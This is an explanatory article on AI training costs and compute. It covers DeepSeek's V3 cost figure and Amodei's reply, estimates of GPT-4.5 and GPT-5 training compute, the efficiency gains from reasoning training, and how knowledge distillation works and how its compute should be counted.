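The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the most widely quoted cost figure in the history of AI. DeepSeek obtained it by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

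| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek did not actually pay this amount, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. Directly below the calculation, the report states that the total covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. For instance, the two models that DeepSeek trained to test multi-token prediction took about 4% as much compute as the final pre-training run, and this was one of several such tests. The total also excludes salaries, and presumably the training of the reasoning model that supplied examples for post-training.

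Few people outside the field noticed the figure until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. DeepSeek's app then rose to the top of Apple's App Store and unsettled US markets, as NBC 5 reported, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Many commentators concluded that DeepSeek had done for under $6 million what had cost American companies billions, but they were comparing the cost of chip time for one model with the total spending of whole companies. Some also thought the $5.6 million was the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for DeepSeek-V3.

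Comparisons between individual models can also mislead. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a cost of $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but OpenAI has never published a cost for that model. The survey also applies DeepSeek's figure to the March 2025 version of V3, although the figure was calculated in December 2024, before that version's additional post-training.

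### Amodei's reply and the trend of 4-fold a year

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, answered the commentary at the end of January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted the $5.6 million figure at face value but rejected the comparison with billions, writing that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H800, worth about $1 billion. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 4% of that number of chips.

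He then argued that the saving was ordinary. The cost of training a model of given quality had long been falling, and he guessed that the current rate was about 4-fold a year. His starting point was the 1.68-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured on image classifiers. He thought that progress had since sped up, and he also wanted to include better chips and more efficient use of them. His argument had three steps:

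- After about a year, the trend makes a model of the same quality 3 to 4 times cheaper.
- DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by an amount worth perhaps a factor of 2 in training cost.
- A cost about 8 times lower than that of the American models would therefore be normal.

Since DeepSeek's saving was no larger than that, he judged it to be on the trend at best, and probably behind it.

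His own figures support the first half of that judgement better than the second. If "a few" tens of millions means $20–40 million, DeepSeek-V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 1.8 to 3.6 times cheaper after allowing for its lower quality. Amodei put the models 7 to 10 months apart. Costs that fall 4-fold a year would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, so DeepSeek-V3 was about on the trend.

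The saving over Llama 3.1, however, was about tenfold in five months. At 4-fold a year, five months would bring a saving of only 1.8-fold, and a tenfold saving would take about 20 months. The saving was so large partly because Meta had given up some efficiency for stability. Measuring from Llama therefore exaggerates the pace of progress, just as measuring the decline in model size from PaLM does.

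Amodei's comparison also has weaknesses. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, and the factor of 2 for quality is his guess about a competitor's model. He was also writing in support of limits on chip exports to China, and an ordinary result suited that argument better than a breakthrough. He set aside reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. The Llama comparison uses published numbers but starts from an inefficient model, so neither comparison gives a reliable annual rate.

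Amodei also predicted that developers would put every gain in efficiency into training better models and keep spending more, because more capable models are so valuable. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling.

### One base model for a year

DeepSeek kept using the expensive part of its work, the base model, throughout 2025.

| Release | Starting weights | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
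| V3, December 2024 | Random | Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1, January 2025 | V3 base | Reasoning, through reinforcement learning |
| V3.1, August 2025 | V3 base, with further training | Direct answers and reasoning in one model |
| V3.2, December 2025 | V3.1 base, with further training | Cheaper attention, much more post-training |
| V4, 2026 | Random | New design and 32–33 trillion tokens |

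*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the V3 base. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each a reward, r, for being correct and in the required format. The training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

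It made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. No human had to write out the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's answers grew longer and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the V3 base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, trained the model on selected answers and general writing, and used reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, again assuming $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million figure for V3, which supports Amodei's guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the base model.

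DeepSeek's model card for V3.1 describes its base as the original V3 base with additional training on long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts from the base of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, and makes only one change to the design, adding a small component called the indexer. The indexer scores the earlier tokens using little compute and selects 2,048 of them for full attention. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in 64.

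The change resembles OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 model, but DeepSeek had to train the new component, the indexer, before using it to select tokens. It froze all the existing weights and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the model's own attention. It then limited attention to the tokens the indexer selected and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the compute used to pre-train V3. The resulting model scored about the same as V3.1-Terminus and was much cheaper to run on long texts.

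The gains in ability came mostly from post-training, on which DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, compared with a reported 0.2% for the original V3. DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields from the same base model, trained a single model on their answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning. A base model from 2024 could therefore still support a competitive product a year later if the developer kept investing in post-training.

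### New weights for V4

DeepSeek replaced the base model in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models with newly pre-trained weights, which the 6ND formula allows a comparison with V3:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
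| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

In DeepSeek's tests of the base models, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It was better on nearly all the knowledge tests and worse on MATH and on BigCodeBench, a programming test. V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters, but its training used three quarters as much compute as V3's original training because DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text.

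The compute saving of a quarter is much smaller than the 8-fold saving that Amodei's rate would give in a year and a half, but it underestimates how much DeepSeek's methods had improved. DeepSeek over-trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3, instead of trying to match V3.2 with as little training as possible. V4-Flash also overtook V3.2 on most tests.

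V4-Pro follows the pattern Amodei described. DeepSeek had learned to train more efficiently, and it used three times V3's compute to make its strongest base model so far. V4-Pro scored 55.2% on a test of short factual questions, compared with 28.3% for V3.2.

The new design would have made it difficult to continue training from the old weights. V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens before attending to them and has wider connections between layers. V4-Flash also has fewer and narrower layers than V3, and V4-Pro has more and larger experts. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

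DeepSeek trained new weights for V4 but reused much of what it had learned from building its earlier models. V4 has the same multi-token prediction module as V3, a similar arrangement of experts, and almost the same tokenizer. DeepSeek extended V3's training text for V4 and trained V4's specialists with an adapted version of V3.2's post-training process. It also adopted Muon, the optimizer from the GPT-2 speedrun, for most of the weights.

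## GPT-4.5 and the smaller training run that replaced it

Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier and had already withdrawn from developers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to post-training, which OpenAI had found could improve its models with much less compute.

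### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" and offered it to developers through its application programming interface (API). According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), the company declined to give the model's size or training compute. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it "very large and compute-intensive" and was already unsure whether to keep it in the API. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These were 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

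OpenAI decided within seven weeks. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models, dates the notice to developers to 14 April and the shutdown to 14 July. The recommended replacement was GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8 per million tokens. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI explained that the new model offered similar or better performance on many important abilities at much lower cost. It published these scores, in percent, along with those of o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers:

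| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| MMLU | 90.8 | 90.2 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 37.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 54.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and at fixing software, and slightly worse on the other four tests. OpenAI claims a lead of 26.6 points on SWE-bench Verified in the text of its announcement, but the published scores differ by only 16.6.

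The results for o3-mini show why a very large model without reasoning training was hard to sell. OpenAI had released o3-mini before GPT-4.5, and o3-mini was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics. But GPT-4.5 was much better at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 15% for o3-mini.

The shutdown in July ended access through the API, but OpenAI could still use GPT-4.5 privately, for example to help train later models.

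### Estimating the two training runs

To estimate what GPT-4.5 cost, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, along with other evidence about the length of the run and the rental price of chips. It gave each input a range:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Values near the middle of the ranges, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, give 187 million chip-hours and a cost of about $370 million. The three low values together give $130 million and the three high ones $1.2 billion, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

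If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, the middle values correspond to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the extremes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶. A separate Epoch AI list of large models gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, a figure that it marks as low-precision and that seems to come from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known training compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of four, and the hardware-based one is therefore probably more accurate.

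The case for GPT-5 is less direct. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure or probability, and calls the conclusion "likely" in one place and "very likely" in another. It bases the conclusion on OpenAI's circumstances, arguing that the company had a cheaper way to improve its models, too few chips to do everything at once, and strong reasons to release something soon.

According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, a training run that continued the pattern of earlier generations would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that this run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. It would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to run ChatGPT and test new methods.

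This makes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a run slightly larger than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had already completed a run of about that size in 2024. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is a reasonable judgement by close observers, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured it.

### The saving from reasoning training

For most language models before late 2024, pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which it trained with reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek later trained R1. Tripling post-training compute could now improve a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

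Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training brings a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train up to the same overall performance:

$200 million + $2 million = $202 million

$20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The total falls by a factor of 9.2. This ratio matters more than the amounts, which do not come from OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the $500 million it estimates for Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

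The same numbers explain why OpenAI put its next dollars into post-training. Tripling the $2 million costs another $4 million, while tripling the $20 million costs another $40 million. But this advantage shrinks as post-training grows. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. If pre-training stays at $20 million, the cost of the next tripling rises quickly:

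| Months later | Post-training | Total | Cost of tripling post-training | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $22 million | $4 million | 18% |
| 4 | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million | 100% |
| 8 | $200 million | $220 million | $400 million | 182% |

After eight months, the model would cost more than the model it was meant to undercut, though it should also be much better. Epoch AI therefore expected cheap gains to last little more than a year from September 2025.

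### Where the factor of ten comes from

Ho and Berg (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, estimated the size of the gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable descendant. First they took several GPT models without reasoning training and fitted an S-shaped curve, f, that gives a test score for each amount of pre-training compute. They then used the curve in reverse, starting from the reasoning model's score, s, to find the compute that would have produced it. Dividing by the compute of the ordinary model, C, gives the gain:

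gain = f⁻¹(s) / C

On GPQA Diamond, a model without reasoning training would have needed about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute to score as well as o1. Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so such a model would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

They repeated the calculation for MATH level 5, a set of difficult school competition problems, and for a mock version of the AIME competition. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had made the second by giving the first some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the original model.

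GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on the gain from reasoning training, because OpenAI scaled up its pre-training without adding reasoning training. By the hardware estimate, it used about seven times as much compute as GPT-4o. It scored 69.5% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 75.7%, so a gain somewhat above 7 is plausible for that test. On AIME 2024, it scored 36.7% and o1 scored 74.3%, which suggests a larger gain in mathematics. GPT-4.5 may be one of the models behind Ho and Berg's curve, in which case the check is not fully independent. If the lower estimate of its compute is right, GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times as much as GPT-4o, and the comparison is not very informative.

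Ho and Berg call their own estimates "highly uncertain". Newer GPT models benefited from better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but Ho and Berg's curve is based on compute alone. It therefore understates how much pre-training compute high scores require, which would make the estimated gain from reasoning too small. Ho and Berg also had few models to work with, and test questions may have leaked into the training text.

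*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to the whole approach because it treats reinforcement learning of this kind as an important change that nobody can really express as efficiency. The objection is strongest where no realistic amount of pre-training would get an ordinary model to the same score. Ho and Berg accept that their larger gains imply training runs that would need more text than exists. The comparison is more realistic for a gain of 10 at GPT-4o's level, since OpenAI did train a model nearly that large.

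### Tasks with little or no gain

Reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. On tasks like these, the gain is a factor of about 1, meaning almost no improvement, and a developer who wants GPT-4.5's quality may still have to pay for pre-training on a similar scale.

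Such tasks were a small minority in Epoch AI's collection, where about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. It is also hard to predict which tasks will benefit. AidanBench tests open-ended, creative answers, which are difficult to check, yet o1 and some smaller reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5 on it.

The 10% figure probably understates the share of everyday tasks that benefit little. Benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers because they are easy to mark, and reasoning training also needs definite answers.

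### Why OpenAI did not apply the method to GPT-4.5

The obvious way to get a model better than either was to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, compute for experiments, or problems to train on to do this well.

Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many problems, often several times each, so an experiment costs more when the model costs more to run. GPT-4.5's output price was 15 times GPT-4o's. If the prices roughly reflected running costs, a series of experiments that cost $1 million on GPT-4o would have cost about $15 million on GPT-4.5, and would also have been slower. The methods were less than a year old and needed many experiments. Developers also had to write or collect problems with reliable answers, which a larger model does not speed up.

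OpenAI was also under pressure to release a better model. Anthropic's models had been ahead in programming, and people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company.

A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

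xAI spent more on training without a clear advantage to show for it. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and that some observers blame weaker methods. Compute was evidently not the only thing holding these models back in 2025.

### The rise in total R&D compute

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose even though the final training run cost less. Epoch AI estimates that this spending, which includes experiments and unreleased models, was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The illustrative saving of $180 million is less than a twentieth of that increase.

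The 2024 figure combines $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training with an estimated $2 billion on research. Reports put the research cost at $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the 2024 total would be $7 billion, still below the 2025 figure. Both figures are uncertain because they rest partly on projections that OpenAI gave investors.

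These totals cover everything OpenAI was developing, and nobody has published the share that went to GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. That is plausible, given how much testing the new methods required, but the totals cannot confirm it.

### Longer answers

Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the total gain to training and half to this longer thinking. If the two parts multiply, each contributes a factor of about 3.2 to a tenfold gain. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who wanted short answers would then need roughly $63 million of pre-training to match GPT-4.5, instead of $20 million.

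Running the model therefore uses up part of the compute saved in training. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model trained with a tenth of the pre-training compute has about a third of the parameters. If it generates 15 times as many tokens per answer, each answer takes nearly five times as much compute as one from the larger model.

Early 2025 prices show a similar pattern. The table uses assumed lengths of 500 tokens for an ordinary answer and 7,500 for one with reasoning, and it leaves out the cost of input.

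| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens written | Price of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $10 | 500 | 0.5 cents |
| GPT-4.5 | $150 | 500 | 7.5 cents |
| o1 | $60 | 7,500 | 45 cents |

An answer from o1 would cost six times as much as one from GPT-4.5. At GPT-4.1's price of $8 per million tokens, however, 7,500 tokens would cost 6 cents, slightly less than GPT-4.5's short answer. A reasoning model can therefore be cheaper to use than a very large ordinary model if the developer can run it cheaply enough.

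*The Price of Progress* (2025), which collects the prices of running benchmarks, finds the same shift across the field. The price of reaching a fixed score fell quickly, but much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because it expected post-training to become too expensive to keep growing at the same rate and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It said the prediction could be wrong if there was too little good pre-training text or too few problems for reinforcement learning.

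OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the forecast remains untested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for training compute, and no outside estimate appears to be public. Test scores are of little use for estimating it because a reasoning model's score also depends on how long it reasons before answering, and Epoch AI does not use scores to estimate such models' training compute. An estimate like the one for GPT-4.5 would require evidence about which chips OpenAI used and for how long.

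The indirect evidence favours the forecast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 Astra with more compute than GPT-4.5 without giving the run a larger share of its budget. It may still have chosen not to, as it did with GPT-5.

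You's expectation that no developer would pre-train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027 is compatible with the forecast, because even the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is well below that amount. OpenAI released a series of models between GPT-5 and GPT-6, up to GPT-5.6, and one of these may already have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Replacements in 2026

GPT-5 did not last long either. OpenAI retired its two main versions from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after their release, and later set 11 December 2026 as the date for removing older versions from the API. OpenAI's notices to developers in April 2026 covered many other models:

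| Model | API shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 23 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| o1 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.5 |

GPT-4's three years in the API show that an expensive model can stay in service long after better ones appear. The notices list the successors but not the amount of compute used to train them.

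Developers' claims about efficiency are about the cost or speed of using a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been faster because it needed fewer steps, which could be true whether its training run was larger or smaller than Sol's.

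Prices are no better a guide. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price, but OpenAI also sells a faster service for the same model at twice the standard rate. OpenAI attributed GPT-4.1's low price to improvements in the systems that run its models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two comparisons of Astra with Anthropic's model that disagree on which is cheaper to use, and explains that the cost of a task depends on the request, the amount of thinking and the software around the model.

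## Large models used to train smaller ones

A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one, even after withdrawing the large model from service or deciding never to release it. This is the most direct way for an earlier model to contribute to a later one, because the later model learns from the earlier one's predictions or writing. The usual count of training compute leaves out the earlier model, so it understates the compute needed to produce the later one.

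### Learning the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary training, the text supplies one right answer at each position, and training raises the probability of that token and lowers all the others. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to the whole vocabulary. Both models read the same text, and training adjusts only the student's weights to reduce the loss

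L = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose that a text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", that the models have reached the last word, and that their vocabulary has only three words. Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's own:

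| Word | Teacher | Student | Change from ordinary training | Change from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The student's distillation loss is

−(0.70 × ln 0.50 + 0.25 × ln 0.20 + 0.05 × ln 0.30) = 0.95

and it would be 0.75 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Ordinary training has targets of 1, 0 and 0, so it lowers "mug" along with "shoe", although people do pour tea into mugs. Distillation raises "mug" slightly and lowers "shoe", so the student learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to work out from many.

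Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and tested it on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained normally made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

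Those small probabilities have little effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided both networks' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. They also found that some ordinary training on the right answers helped.

### Learning from text the teacher wrote or graded

In a weaker form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. If the teacher completes the tea sentence 100 times, about 70 copies will end in "cup", 25 in "mug" and 5 in "shoe". The student can learn the same probabilities from these copies, but it needs many sentences to learn what it could learn from one with the full distribution. However, the developer needs only the teacher's text. The method also works when the two models have different tokenizers,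 which make it difficult to match probabilities token by token.

A teacher can also grade text it did not write. Hugging Face used a large model this way when it filtered web pages for FineWeb-Edu. During reinforcement learning, a reward model derived from the teacher can score the student's answers. A score carries much less information than a probability distribution, but it lets the student learn from its own answers.

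### DistilBERT and its 3%

The best-known early demonstration in language used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student model with half as many layers, trained to match BERT's probabilities for missing words. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5.

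That percentage makes DistilBERT look closer to BERT than it was, because ELMo, an older system, reached 86% of BERT's score on the same tests. DistilBERT also lost more accuracy on some tests than on others. On one GLUE test, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 69.3% and DistilBERT scored 59.9%, while guessing would give about 50%.

Epoch AI's essay on software progress also quotes a claim that DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, and infers a 30- to 40-fold saving. This seems to be a mistake. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this only with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that its developers trained with much more compute, using 1,024 V100s for a day. That is 24,576 chip-hours, and 720 is 2.9% of it. The 3% is therefore a share of RoBERTa's compute,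 and the saving over BERT must have been much smaller.

DistilBERT learned from BERT's predictions, but it also started with some of BERT's weights, because Sanh and colleagues copied every second layer of BERT into it before training. Starting from random weights instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, while removing the part of the loss that matched BERT's probabilities lowered it by 3.0 points.

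### When distillation beats ordinary training

Researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford ran a much larger test in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and compared each student with a model of the same size trained on text alone.

With a modest amount of text, the distilled students had a lower loss than students trained in the ordinary way. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always caught up, though this took longer for larger students. The teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time could replace a large one. But beyond a certain point the student could no longer imitate a better teacher well, and further improvement in the teacher made the student worse.

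Distillation can save compute when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or training several students. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one small model, ordinary training produces a better model for the same total compute. These findings are based on loss on ordinary web text, so they don't show how much a student gains from a teacher's worked solutions in mathematics or programming.

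### Counting the teacher's compute

The full compute behind a distilled model has three parts. With N and D as the parameters and training tokens of the student (S) and the teacher (T), it is approximately

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term covers the student's training, the second covers the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's training. Predictions take 2 operations per parameter, instead of the 6 for training, because the teacher's weights stay the same. The usual convention counts only the first term.

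Training a teacher the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, and generating the teacher's predictions for those tokens takes another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer can train the teacher once and use it for several students. If the students all train on the same text, the developer can also store the teacher's predictions and reuse them.

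| Number of students | FLOP per student, stored predictions | FLOP per student, new predictions each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Teacher left out | 4.2 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² |

With the teacher included, a single student takes 18 times as much compute as the conventional count gives. Suppose that ordinary training would need 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to produce an equally good model of the same size. By the conventional count, distillation needs a quarter of that. With the teacher included and its predictions stored, distillation needs about four and a half times as much compute as ordinary training for one student, slightly more per student for five, and about half as much per student for twenty.

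Even when the teacher already exists, using it takes compute and storage. In this example, generating its predictions takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing the full predictions for a trillion tokens of text would mean saving 10¹⁷ probabilities. Developers can save space by storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position.

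Epoch AI warns in its essay that leaving out the teacher's compute can make software progress look faster than it is. If a distilled model needs a tenth of the training compute to match an older model, a trend line will show a tenfold efficiency gain, even if most of the compute went into the teacher. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward its students would also be wrong if the developer had trained the teacher mainly to sell it.

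Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, look at each company's total R&D compute, so they don't have to divide it among individual models. That total includes compute used for synthetic data (text written by models) and for models the company never released. It doesn't show how much compute went into any one student model.

### Whether distillation can raise the frontier

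Anson Ho argues in his Epoch AI essay that distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier but does not by itself advance it. The Apple and Oxford results support this view, since ordinary training always matched distillation when both had enough compute.

However, some student models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* had a lower loss than their teachers, and *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier work in which students as large as their teachers did as well or better. This is weak evidence against Ho, because a student that outperforms its teacher only raises the frontier if the teacher was the best model available.

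Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks of the same design as one Google had used for voice search on Android phones. They averaged the ten networks' predictions, then trained a single network of the same size to reproduce the average, a method called distillation. One network trained normally classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%. Distillation produced a better network of that size than ordinary training did, but it required training ten other networks first.

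The more serious challenge comes from teachers that use extra compute on each answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts. In 16 independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If a program can check the answers, the developer can keep the correct solutions and train a new model on them. The new model may then solve such problems on the first attempt more often than its teacher could.

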